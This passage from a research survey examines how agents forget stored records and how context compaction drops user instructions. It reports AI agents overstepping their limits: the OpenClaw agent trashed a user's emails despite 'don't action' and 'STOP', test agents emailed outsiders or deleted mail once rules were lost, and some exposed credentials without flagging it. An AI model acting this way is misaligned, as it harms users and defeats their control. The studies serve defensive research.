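*When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) varies the length of memory directly. The agent leaves home each day to find food on a 15-by-15 grid with barriers in about 30% of cells. It sees only the adjacent cells and records each as empty, blocked or containing food. It learns from experience how likely a record of each type and age is to be correct, and uses these probabilities to build a map and plan a path.

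With a tenth of the barriers moving every day and occasional errors in the agent's movements, this planner needed 80 steps on average to reach the food. A simpler agent that followed the smell of the food and otherwise moved mostly at random needed 200. When movements were exact, the planner's advantage grew on larger grids. But the planner tracks its position by counting its own moves, so movement errors make it store records under the wrong cells, and with enough errors it did worse than the agent that followed the smell.

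In another test, the food moved between corners of the grid, either in a fixed order or at random. The table shows the planner's average number of steps for each number of days of records it kept.

| Days kept | Two corners, in turn | Two corners, at random | Four corners, in turn | Four corners, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 178 | 124 | 182 | 179 |
| 2 | 28.4 | 81.1 | 192 | 165 |
| 5 | 34.7 | 59.2 | 33.1 | 159 |
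| 10 | 29.7 | 55.3 | 41.4 | 129 |

If the food visits the corners in a fixed order, the memory has to cover one full cycle, and more adds little. But if the food moves at random, a run of days in one corner can erase all records of the others. With four corners and five days of records, the chance that today's corner is missing from memory is 0.75^5, or 24%, and with ten days it falls to 6%.

The planner treats any cell without a record as empty. This default is sensible for barriers, since it encourages exploration and a wrong guess adds only a few steps. But it would send the warehouse robot across the weak floor as soon as the record of that hazard expired.

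An agent can also archive old places instead of deleting them. RTAB-Map, a robot mapping system by Mathieu Labbé and François Michaud, keeps recent and frequently observed places in working memory and transfers the others to long-term memory, starting with those rarely seen. When the robot recognises a place, the system can bring that place's neighbours back into working memory. If such a map included hazards, recognising junction 4 could restore the warning about the corridor before the robot turned.

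### A history tree with expiry dates

Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, gave a humanoid robot a tree of memories so that it could answer questions about its past. Observations are at the bottom, with events, goals and increasingly broad summaries above them. Each node has an expiry time:

expiry = end of the event + Δt × γ

The default lifetime Δt depends on the level and might be 15 minutes for an observation and a day for a goal. The factor γ is 1 at the lower levels and doubles with each higher level of summaries.

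When a node expires, a language model rates its relevance as a number α and extends its life by α × Δt, or keeps it forever. The model follows a list of written rules and is told to forget anything no rule protects. Users supply the rules. If someone asks about an event the robot has forgotten, they can tell it to remember such events in future.

The researchers tested the system on histories made from 20.5 hours of robot recordings, using 50 pairs of questions. The robot received feedback after the first question in each pair, and the second asked about a similar event later on. The share of answers that were at least partly correct rose from 24% to 48%. In a version without forgetting, the share fell from 56% to 36% as the tree grew, and the tree ended with about twice as many nodes. The final difference between the two versions is six answers out of 50.

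When the system forgets a node, it leaves a placeholder marking the period the node covered. The system can then distinguish a period when nothing happened from one whose details it has deleted, which an ordinary store can't do.

For rare hazards, the feedback comes too late. The researchers designed the simulated household tasks so that the detailed records needed for the first question had always expired by the time the user asked it. After feedback, the records had still expired for 64% of second questions in short histories and 80% in long ones, though a surviving summary could sometimes supply the answer. A user can write a rule about weak floors in advance. Without one, the record of the first fall is kept only if the language model identifies it as important unprompted, despite instructions that make forgetting the default.

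## Memory stores that language-model agents keep between tasks

A language-model agent can store a record of what it did in a finished task and retrieve it when a similar task arrives. Retrieved records go directly into the model's prompt as examples to follow, whereas Bärmann and colleagues' robot used its memories to answer questions about the past.

Suppose a language model now runs the warehouse robot and stores each delivery as one record, with the order, the route and the outcome. A typical agent of this kind repeats five steps:

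1. It searches the store for the records whose tasks most resemble the new one, often by comparing embeddings.
2. It puts the closest few into the model's context as worked examples.
3. The model plans and carries out the task.
4. The agent decides whether to write the task and its own actions to the store.
5. At intervals, or when the store is full, it deletes records.

### How two systems choose what to prune

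*Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) presents MaRS, a state graph with separate node types for episodes, facts, social relationships and tasks. Each node carries its source, its length in tokens and a sensitivity rating. When the graph exceeds its token budget, one of six policies determines what to remove. Three are FIFO, LRU and random removal. The other three are priority decay, which also weighs importance; reflection-summary, which replaces related episodes with a summary; and a hybrid policy, which applies age, importance and summarising in stages.

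In 300 simulated runs at five memory budgets, the hybrid policy had the best overall score, about 0.911. That score combines coherence, completed goals, social recall, privacy and cost, so it doesn't measure whether the agent avoids accidents. The policies can also take sensitivity into account, which could make them more likely to delete private warnings that are dangerous to forget, such as a patient's allergy.

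Mi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Darwinian Memory*, designed a store for agents that operate phone apps. A planner divides each job into smaller steps, and each record holds a sequence of taps and swipes that the agent can replay when the same step comes up again. Every record has a survival value:

S = [ln(1 + n) + v] × 1/(1 + e^(β(Δt − T))) × 1/(1 + γK)

Here n is the number of times the agent has reused the record, and v is a temporary bonus for new records. The second factor falls as Δt, the time since the last retrieval, approaches and passes a half-life T. This half-life grows with reuse. In the third factor, K is the number of times the record has failed a check after being replayed. The constants β and γ set the strength of the two penalties. With γ = 1, the first failed check halves the record's value.

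When the store is full, the system ranks the records by their survival value, S, and deletes those past the point where the values bend most sharply into a low tail. If the value at that point is average or higher, the system enlarges the store instead, up to a fixed maximum. A record the agent has never reused scores ln 1 = 0 for use, so once its bonus for newness ends, its survival value is zero whatever it contains.

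Mi and colleagues also count how often each plan fails. The system estimates a failure rate μ from the plan's own record and the average for all plans, subtracts the uncertainty σ, and suppresses the plan if the result exceeds a threshold. This lets the system keep evidence of failure without keeping the bad sequence of actions. But the score does not account for how much harm a failure does. Suppose the average failure rate is 20% and has the weight of ten observations. A plan that has failed once in 100 attempts then scores 0.01 and an untested plan scores 0.08, so the system would rate the tried plan as safer even if its one failure had erased the phone's data.

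On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, the best agent succeeded 66.4% of the time with the full system, 39.2% without pruning, and 41.0% with no memory. Removing any other tested part of the system also brought the success rate below that of the agent with no memory, so the 27-point difference from pruning depends on how the parts work together. On the hardest tasks, the success rate was 26.3% with or without pruning.

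### Agents follow the records they retrieve

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied how adding and deleting records affects behaviour, using three agents:

- **EHRAgent** writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records. It worked through 2,392 questions, retrieving four records for each.
- **AgentDriver** plans a car's path for the next three seconds. It handled 2,000 driving scenes, retrieving one record for each.
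- **CIC-IoT Agent** identifies types of attack from network traffic. It classified 1,200 cases, retrieving three records for each.

The researchers compared each new task with the tasks in the retrieved records, and the agent's output with the outputs in those records. When the tasks were very similar, the outputs usually were too. The researchers call this *experience-following*. The correlation alone doesn't prove that the agent copies the retrieved outputs, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

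A second experiment gives better evidence that the content of stored records affects what an agent does. Using AgentDriver, Xiong and colleagues kept the same retrieved tasks but replaced the agent's own stored paths with the correct ones, and performance improved at once. When they instead added random errors to the initial records, performance fell rapidly within 500 tasks.

Copying also lets errors spread. An agent that retrieves a flawed path plans a similar one and may store the new path as a record, which it can retrieve in later tasks. When AgentDriver stored everything, or everything that a language model approved, it fell further behind the version with corrected records over time. When it stored only paths close to the correct one, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks it did slightly better than the corrected version.

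For the same reason, deletion can change behaviour immediately. Suppose the record most similar to a new order describes the longer route to aisle 7. If the robot deletes it, the next most similar record may describe an older delivery straight through the east corridor, and the model tends to follow that one. In a replay buffer, by contrast, a single deletion only slightly changes the mix of training data.

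Most of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that newer ones have long outperformed. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern on the driving task, but current models may be better at rejecting bad examples.

### What the three agents gained from deletion

Xiong and colleagues tested two reasons for deleting a record. The first is lack of use, meaning the agent has retrieved the record no more than α times since an earlier check. EHRAgent checked every 200 tasks with α = 0, so it deleted any record it had not retrieved in that period.

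The other is poor results in the tasks that retrieved the record. If the agent has retrieved it m times, and Φ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the agent deletes it when m is large enough and

(1/m) ΣΦ ≤ β

EHRAgent required more than five retrievals. It used β = 0.7 when it could check the correct answers. In their revised paper, Xiong and colleagues (2026) describe these later results as free quality labels for the stored records.

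The table shows each agent's success rate, with the final number of records in brackets. "Approved" means a language model judged the output acceptable, and "correct" means the researchers found that it matched the right answer.

| Added | Deleted | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Everything | Nothing | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
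| Approved | Nothing | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Approved | Little used | 30.3% (379) | 36.4% (426) | 59.6% (163) |
| Approved | Poor results | 32.0% (1,818) | 34.0% (1,019) | 53.1% (1,115) |
| Approved | Both rules | 29.5% (377) | 35.6% (372) | 53.8% (160) |
| Correct | Nothing | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Correct | Little used | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
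| Correct | Poor results | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Correct | Both rules | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

Deleting little-used records shrank the stores by 60–85% and changed the success rate by at most 1.5 points. Most of the records were therefore redundant for average performance, but some may still have been needed to prevent a rare accident.

Deleting records with poor results helped when the researchers supplied the correct answers. EHRAgent and CIC-IoT Agent each gained about four points, while AgentDriver's gain of 0.9 points could be chance. When a language model judged the results instead, the same rule lowered CIC-IoT Agent's score by 7.6 points. An agent in real use rarely has the correct answers, so the results in the lower rows are closer to an upper limit than to what a designer should expect.

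The paper's formula for combining the two rules multiplies their conditions, so it would delete only records that meet both. But the stores in the table are small, which suggests that the agents deleted any record that met either condition.

When the researchers limited EHRAgent to 100 records, selective adding and deleting still did better than a fixed set of the same size. They also sorted the tasks into three groups and presented one group after another, so the kind of task changed abruptly. In this test, EHRAgent did better with both rules than when it deleted only by results.

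### A store in which every action works

An agent that stores only successes loses its evidence about how often an action fails. Suppose a delivery robot has made 100 deliveries by each of two routes, and 99 succeeded on the first and 60 on the second. Its store then holds 99 records of the first route and 60 of the second, all successful, so both routes appear to work every time. The larger number of records for the first route still hints that it is more reliable, but deleting little-used records may remove that hint too.

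Deleting records based on later results doesn't correct this picture. Suppose the robot has retrieved one record of the shortcut for 100 deliveries. Ninety-nine went well, and one ended in a fall when the floor collapsed. The record's average score is 0.99, so the robot keeps it. The formula scores the fall as zero, the same as a late delivery, and a robot that stores only successes never records the fall.

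The same rule can delete a useful warning. The robot retrieves a warning about weak floors mainly when an order takes it somewhere difficult. Suppose such deliveries succeed 40% of the time without the warning and 60% with it. The warning's average result will be about 0.6, and with β = 0.7 the robot is likely to delete it, because the rule compares that average with a fixed threshold and not with the success rate without the warning.

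In *Let Them Sleep*, Chauhan, Revankar and colleagues (2026) report a case of this error. Their system enters a "sleep" phase after every ten tasks and whenever failures become more frequent. It groups the recent failures, writes a short rule for each group and deletes the original records. A rule fades unless new experience supports it. The system applies a rule to a whole category of tasks if it holds in three contexts, and to all tasks if it holds in five.

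On questions about long conversations, this raised accuracy by 7.6 points to 72.8%, with about 472 stored records instead of 675. In tests of whether answers reflected the latest facts, consistency rose from 80.6% to 92.5%. The paper also reports a 9.1-point gain on software problems, but this evidence is weaker because it comes from a simulation.

In one conversation, which had a natural error rate of 35%, the system instead finished 19.5 points below the baseline after going through 21 sleep phases and deleting 43% of the store. Chauhan and colleagues blame their assumption that a memory involved in a failure had caused it. The assumption holds when the memory is stale, but not when the task is hard. Since a rise in failures triggers another sleep phase, each wrong deletion may also have led to others.

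This design handles rare hazards poorly even when the system writes the right rule. After one fall, the robot would replace its record of the hazard with a rule to avoid the east corridor. That rule needs new experience to stay in memory, but a robot that obeyed it would avoid the corridor and not get that experience.

### Keeping failures as warnings

Records of past errors can help an agent predict its environment. In *Speculate with Memory* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a small model guesses what will happen next while the main agent waits, so that the next step can start early. In simulated household tasks, its guesses exactly matched the environment's response 23.8% of the time when it could retrieve similar past episodes. Adding records of its earlier wrong guesses and the actual outcomes raised this to 38.6%. In planning puzzles, the same addition raised accuracy from 19.0% to 33.0%.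 These records describe failed predictions rather than failed tasks, but a rule that discards anything marked as an error would delete them.

Li and colleagues also tried pruning. They ranked episodes lower if both the task and the prediction had failed, ranked actions lower if the model often mispredicted them, and left out near-duplicates. Accuracy on the household tasks barely changed, from 40.0% to 40.4%. This is weak evidence about eviction from a full store, because the store held only hundreds of episodes and the method changed what the model retrieved without deleting anything. Bad records also do less damage here than in Mi and colleagues' phone agent, which replays stored actions. If the small model guesses wrong, the system discards the guess and the main agent continues as usual.

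Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard*, store failures separately as warnings, so that the agent doesn't mistake them for instructions. After each task, a language model checks the attempt and gives it a score and a confidence level, which stay attached to any record made from it. The system ranks ordinary records for retrieval by

0.40 × relevance + 0.25 × quality + 0.10 × applicability + 0.10 × recency + 0.15 × successful reuse

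minus penalties for conflict with other records, staleness and doubts raised by the check. For warnings, the positive part is

0.45 × relevance + 0.30 × quality + 0.25 × applicability

with penalties for conflict, staleness and being too general. The second formula doesn't reward recency or reuse. A warning therefore doesn't drop in the ranking merely because the agent has avoided the danger for a long time, although it can still drop if the system considers it stale.

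In one web task, an agent searched for a customer and edited the wrong order because it assumed the first row was the right one. A system that turned this attempt into advice could instruct the next agent to edit the first row. MemGuard instead withheld that advice and supplied a warning to check the row's exact identifier.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on command-line, software and web tasks. With the model Qwen-3.5-Plus, warnings made up 24% to 34% of active records, depending on the type of task. Removing them lowered success by 1.1 to 1.9 points and made the agent take more steps. Removing the rules for merging, resolving conflicts and archiving lowered success by 3.7 to 6.4 points.

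The researchers also varied the maximum number of active records on two sets of web tasks.

| Capacity | Success on WebArena | Success on Mind2Web | Retrieval time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 54.6% | 48.7% | 18–19 ms |
| 256 | 56.9% | 50.4% | 24–25 ms |
| 512 | 58.4% | 51.8% | 31–33 ms |
| 1,024 | 57.7% | 51.5% | 46–49 ms |

Reducing the capacity from 512 to 128 lowered scores by three to four points. Wang and colleagues attribute the slight decline at 1,024 to marginal and conflicting records, but the decline is no larger than the usual variation between runs. At a capacity of 512, the stores ended with 418 and 463 active records, so doubling the limit may have made little difference to what they kept.

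In an audit of 200 failure records that could plausibly mislead the agent, 31 stayed active as warnings. The system rejected, merged or archived the others, or provisionally kept them out of use. The most common fault, found in 56 records, was an overly general warning. The audit does not show how many sound warnings the system removed.

The language model wrongly accepted 60 attempts in the 800 checks that the researchers reviewed. Of the resulting records, 22 became active, 12 influenced a later action and 6 were linked to a later failure.

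### When forgetting makes an agent safer

A growing memory can also make an agent less safe, even if each record is harmless on its own. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant at a medical practice that stores notes about one diabetic patient's treatment. Months later, it includes them in a reply to another diabetic patient who asks about medication.

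The researchers tested eight types of memory on simulated office work at a medical practice and a university, and on real emails from Enron. After every 200 interactions, they froze the memory and gave the agent the same 40 requests. Keeping the requests fixed separates the effect of a larger memory from the effect of more sensitive incoming work. The researchers counted a violation as caused by memory only if the response was unsafe, the same model responded safely without memory, and the unsafe content came from a retrieved record.

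In the simulated offices, the violation rate rose to 30–50% with memories that searched widely through old records. With a short-term memory that kept only recent interactions, the rate stayed flat, often at 10–20%. Shuffling past interactions mostly left the rise in place, so the amount of accumulated content mattered more than its order. These rates exaggerate everyday risk because the researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot. Randomly chosen requests gave lower rates but the same upward trend.

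A second test used agents that work directly on a user's computer. Each had its own note describing a routine that would expose a password or other credential. The researchers left the note unchanged and added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless records to memory. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agents exposed credentials more often as the memory grew, and none ever flagged the problem. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that the extra text distracts the model from its safety instructions and makes handling credentials seem routine.

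This is good evidence for forgetting private details, outdated facts and clutter, but it doesn't show that forgetting hazards is safe. The measure counts cases in which memory made a safe response unsafe, not cases in which a remembered warning made an unsafe response safe. A separate comparison found more violations overall with memory than without it. However, ordinary office work may give the agent few chances to learn from past accidents.

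A short-term memory gains this safety by deleting everything old. The warehouse robot would lose both a customer's former address and the record of the collapsing floor. An agent could avoid the leak without deleting either record by checking the retrieved records before the model responds. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built such a check, and it caught 97.0% of violations in the medical data and 98.4% in the university data, but probably around half of its warnings were false alarms.

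### Separating what is stored from what is used

Li and Li's system applies the same idea to every question, selecting what the model may use from its full archive. It assigns each fact to a slot defined by subject, relation and scope, such as "Mira, employer, current". A new value replaces an old one only within the same slot, so a change of Mira's employer doesn't affect the stored location of the new employer.

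The tests show that limiting which stored facts the model uses affects accuracy even when nothing is deleted from the archive. When the system continued to treat outdated facts as current, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 60.3% on questions about updated knowledge, and from 91.9% to 68.6% on questions about a long conversation. When it had to select facts before seeing the question, accuracy fell to 82.1% on the first set and 77.9% on the second. Permanent deletion always has this second problem, because the system must choose which records to delete before anyone knows what the agent will need.

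A builder's report that the east corridor is sound should replace the robot's warning about the floor, but a single safe crossing should not. What gets replaced depends on how the language model defines the slots. If it files both the fall and the safe crossing under "east corridor, latest outcome", questions about the present will return the crossing and not the fall. Unlike an eviction, this mistake is reversible, because the record of the fall is still in the archive.

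Li and Li's token budget limits only the selected evidence, so the archive can keep growing, and a language model has to read the stored history to make each selection. Private data also stays in the archive after the system stops using it. If the archive has a fixed capacity, it needs an eviction rule too.

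## What language-model agents lose when context is compacted

A language-model agent can also lose records in the middle of a task, when a long job fills its context window and triggers compaction.

### One compaction, step by step

Suppose the language model that runs the warehouse robot handles a whole shift as one conversation. First thing in the morning, a supervisor writes, "Don't use the east corridor until I say so." By the afternoon, the conversation also contains hundreds of orders, maps and sensor readings. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe what usually happens next:

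1. After each turn, the software around the model counts the tokens in the conversation. It starts a compaction when the count reaches a threshold, typically 90–95% of the window.
2. It asks a model, usually the same one, to summarise the work so far. The prompt in their tests asks for what the agent has done, what comes next and any constraints from the user that should persist.
3. It opens a fresh context containing the system prompt (the operator's fixed instructions), the summary and an instruction to continue.
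4. When that context fills up, the model writes a new summary from the old one and everything that has happened since.

The supervisor's message is now in the agent's context only if the summary repeats it. If the first summary leaves it out, later summaries can't restore it, because none of their source text contains it.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compacted conversations of about 100,000 tokens into summaries that were on average 182 times shorter. The length of a summary hardly depended on the length of the conversation. The summary of a 100,000-token conversation was at most 1.28 times as long as that of a 10,000-token one, so the longer the conversation, the less space the summary has for each part of it.

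Some systems delete old material instead of summarising it. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) calls this masking and gives clearing old tool results as a popular example. It reports that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI summarise by default, and that some developers now train models to compact context.

Summarization and FIFO eviction both lowered an agent's success rate in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026). Across 168 tasks in simulated phone and web apps, the agent succeeded 84.1% of the time with its full history, 76.8% with summaries and 53.2% with FIFO. On the easiest tasks, FIFO did almost as well as the full history, but on the hardest its success rate was 18.5%, compared with 69.8% for the full history. The task instruction stayed in the context throughout, so the agent lacked only the record of its own work.

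### A missing link

Some records are useful only in combination with others. Song (2026), in *When Retrieval Fails Before It Begins*, gives an example with three facts:

- Alice is assigned to backup bundle M.
- Bundle M maps to clearance N.
- Clearance N permits deletion of the encrypted backup.

Suppose an agent needs three stored facts to answer whether Alice may delete the encrypted backup. The first fact mentions Alice and the third mentions deletion and the backup, but the second shares no words with the question. A store that keeps the records most similar to the question will therefore evict the second fact first, and no search can then connect Alice to her permission.

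Song's remedy raises the score of any record that a relevant record depends on. Each record i first gets a relevance rᵢ, which compares its embedding eᵢ with the question's embedding g:

rᵢ = exp(g·eᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(g·eₖ/τ)

The constant τ, set to 0.25, controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. The retention score is then

Iᵢ = rᵢ + λ Σⱼ rⱼ

where the sum covers only the records j that depend directly on record i. Song set λ to 1. The store keeps the records with the highest scores until the next one would exceed the token budget.

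Suppose the three facts have relevances of 0.10, 0.02 and 0.30, and an unrelated note about backups has 0.15. The middle fact ranks last by relevance alone. Under the new rule, it scores 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.32 and ranks first. The fact about Alice gains only the middle fact's original relevance, because the rule passes support across just one link, so its score of 0.12 is still below the unrelated note's.

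Song tested the rule on stores of 20 records, with a budget twice the length of the chain. When the embeddings reflected only shared words, keeping the most similar records preserved the whole chain in 3% of runs, while the one-link rule preserved it in 90%. In the three runs where the rule failed, the store had lost the first fact in the chain. When the embeddings also reflected meaning, the rule raised the share from 23% to 100%. With 50 records and word-based embeddings, the rule preserved the chain in only 33% of runs on the harder of two tasks, but it still never failed when the embeddings also reflected meaning.

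The rule was tested under favourable conditions. The benchmark supplied the correct dependencies, which a real agent would have to work out. If the agent misses a dependency, the record falls back to its ordinary relevance, but a false dependency can rank an irrelevant record above a necessary one. The store also had the question when it selected which records to keep. Permanent deletion has to happen before the question arrives, and Li and Li's tests showed how much that can reduce accuracy.

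A record of a hazard may also be too many links away from the robot's order for the rule to give it much protection. Suppose the order names a customer. One record places the customer's goods in aisle 7, a second gives the east corridor as the way to aisle 7, and a third reports the corridor's collapsed floor. Even if the agent had declared every link, the rule would protect the second record but give the third little protection.

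### Letting the agent declare what it depends on

In *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026), the agent itself records which parts of its work depend on others as it goes. It marks each stretch of work as exploration, such as reading files, or action, such as editing them. When it starts an action, it names the earlier explorations that the action relies on.

Once the context exceeds its token budget, a fixed procedure deletes material without calling a language model. It starts with the oldest finished action, removing large tool outputs first, then smaller ones, and finally everything left from that action. It can delete an exploration only after every action that relies on it has been deleted. It never deletes the user's messages, and if it can't meet the budget without doing so, it reports the problem.

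An agent using GPT-5.4 with a context budget of 80,000 tokens worked through 89 terminal tasks in one session, processing more than 80 million tokens in total. It scored 68.25%, compared with 68.40% when each task had a fresh session. Continually deleting context evidently did little harm, but the tasks were independent, so the agent never needed anything from an earlier one.

Semenov and Dorofeev also tested agents on a sequence of four related tasks in the Linux kernel's source code. With ordinary compaction, the summary described what the first task had achieved but omitted details that the second needed, so the agent had to explore the code again. With structured eviction, the agent still had those details. Both agents completed the first three tasks and struggled with the last, where the one using structured eviction got stuck in a loop and needed human help. This single comparison illustrates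 how compaction can lose useful details, but doesn't establish how often that loss matters.

The method relies on accurate labels. If the agent marks an exploration as an action, the method deletes that exploration too early. If the agent omits a dependency, the method can delete information that a remaining action needs. A smaller budget of about 50,000 tokens didn't reduce accuracy, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent reread code it had already examined.

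For the warehouse robot, the supervisor's message would be kept because it came from a user. A fall during a delivery would be part of an action, and actions are evicted first. Semenov and Dorofeev chose this order because the effects of an action persist in the environment, where the agent can inspect them later. That is reasonable for an edited file, but a robot that checks the floor by driving over it may fall again.

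### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. In posts that Willison (2026) quotes, she says she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction".

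Yue's screenshots show the agent running commands to trash old emails while she typed "Do not do that" and then "STOP OPENCLAW". She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that Yue had used the test inbox for weeks and called the episode a "rookie mistake".

Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails. Compaction is Yue's own explanation. Gizmodo reports that the agent later said it remembered the instruction and had violated it, but that is weak evidence of what its context contained when it acted. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored messages that arrived afterwards.

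If Yue's explanation is right, weeks of testing could not have revealed the fault. The test inbox was too small to fill the agent's context, so her instruction always stayed there.

Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with 460 emails and an agent using the open model gpt-oss-120b. The user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act until instructed. The software compacted the conversation once it passed 100,000 tokens, and the user then sent a neutral message such as "Keep going." The researchers made 20 compacted conversations and continued each one five times, with a different message each time.

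The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100 continuations. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 of the 100, and the agent violated it in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%).

Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the violations from 30 to 13, so the loss of the instruction explains much of the problem but not all of it. In one of the remaining cases, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. The summaries may also have contributed by changing the task, since at least one had turned a request for suggestions into a job of deleting promotional and spam emails.

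### How often summaries keep an instruction

Wang and colleagues then measured the loss more broadly. They wrote 15 standing instructions, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf", and inserted one at a time into the first user message of a long conversation. After compaction, a language model judged whether the instruction was still there. On average, 17% of the instructions survived. The table shows the survival rate for some of the methods.

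| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompt with a section for constraints | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompt with a section for constraints | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

Keeping only the last five turns is a first-in, first-out (FIFO) policy, so it almost always removes an instruction given at the beginning. With summaries, retention was 98% in research tasks and 6.7% in chats, using the same model and prompt. The chats are an unusually hard case because the researchers joined over a hundred separate conversations to make each one. The GPT-5.4-mini conversations were also about twice as long as the others.

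A further test used 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues, to check that the result didn't depend on inserted instructions. No method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints.

Instructions survived compaction more often when the conversation was shorter and when they came later in it. In the tool-use conversations, gpt-oss-120b with the constraints section kept 36% of instructions from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. A prohibition that a user gives only once, at the start of a long job, is therefore the most likely to be lost.

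Turning compaction off might not be enough, because an instruction can lose much of its influence in a long context before anything deletes it. When the model had the full 100,000-token conversation, including the instruction, it chose the compliant answer in 59–71% of two-option questions, compared with 46–51% without the instruction. Placing the instruction after the summary, just before the question, raised compliance to at least 93%.

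### Whether the missing rule causes the violation

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested the link between lost rules and forbidden actions more directly. Each episode began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by routine work and then a request that would break the rule. A program checked the agent's last tool call, so the main result didn't depend on a language model's judgement.

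The experiment used nine tasks and seven models, for 1,323 episodes across all conditions. When the rule was fully visible, no model broke it. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30%, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. With no rule, the rate was 47%, so on average compaction removed well over half of the rule's effect.

The agents broke the rule in 38% of cases when compaction removed it and in 0% when it survived. This comparison alone can't prove that the missing rule was responsible, because a summary that keeps the rule may also be better in other ways. Chen therefore took summaries that had left the rule out and put it back by hand, which reduced GLM-5.1's violation rate from 60% to 0%. The model also never broke the rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. The missing text therefore caused the violations, at least for this model and at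 this length.

Chen also gave agents summaries written by a different model. The table shows the violation rates, with 15 runs per cell.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record came mainly from its own summaries. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries instead, it broke the rules more than half the time. The agent also matters, since with the same DeepSeek summaries one agent broke the rules 93% of the time and another 33%. Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent is therefore too strong.

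The type of rule mattered too. For five organisational rules, such as a spending limit or a required region for new software, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points. For four strong safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, it raised them by only 6. Models often follow these norms without being given a rule, so losing the rule changes little. A ban on the east corridor is more like the organisational rules, because general training could not teach a model that this floor is weak.

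Deleting the oldest turns led to violations in 38% of cases, compared with 26% for summarizing. Keeping both the oldest and newest turns led to none, because the rule was in the oldest turns. The violation rate rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds.

Text from outside sources can also cause an agent to lose a rule during compaction.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

Chen's remedy, called pinning, stores each rule separately and inserts it word for word after every compaction. The pinned text averaged about 47 tokens and reduced violations to 0% for all seven models. Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious, as they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was unpinned in the full context.

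Putting the rule in the system prompt worked equally well in software that protects that prompt. But many rules come from elsewhere, and compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule came from a user's message, 45 when it came from a memory store and 33 when it came from a tool.

Pinning only works for rules that the software can identify and quote, so it can't protect an expectation that nobody has stated. A pinned rule also fails if the agent believes a false claim that the rule has been withdrawn. In a test of this weakness, violations rose to 17%, and labelling the rule with its origin only reduced them to 10%. Chen argues that real rule changes need a channel outside the text that the model reads.

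Wang and colleagues used a small language model to find the rules automatically. The model reads each user message as it arrives and adds any standing instruction to a register, which the software attaches to every summary. The register captured 90–95% of the instructions, and compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%. By contrast, changing the ordinary summary prompt to request that instructions be preserved raised retention in chats to no more than 38%.

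The register includes only what users say, so it would record the supervisor's ban on the east corridor but not the robot's discovery that the floor had collapsed, which arrives as a sensor reading. To protect such hazard records, the software would also have to scan tool results, which far outnumber user messages.

### When the summary changes the instruction

A summary can also mislead the agent by adding to the history. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from agent systems, and 21 of them include a request for decisions or next steps. The summariser must then work out what the agent should do, and the agent can't tell these conclusions from recorded facts.

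In 667 summaries written with OpenClaw's prompt, only 3.4% of exact identifiers, such as names and codes, had no source in the tool outputs or the previous summary, compared with 67.7% of to-do items. Both figures are upper limits, because the automatic judge tended to mark supported entries as unsupported.

In one task, a user asked the agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the film list, and the agent sent every title, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs and found that 29 followed a specific entry in a summary. In 15 of those, the entry had changed the meaning of a constraint. For example, "avoid the east corridor" might become "take the east corridor only if the other route is busy".

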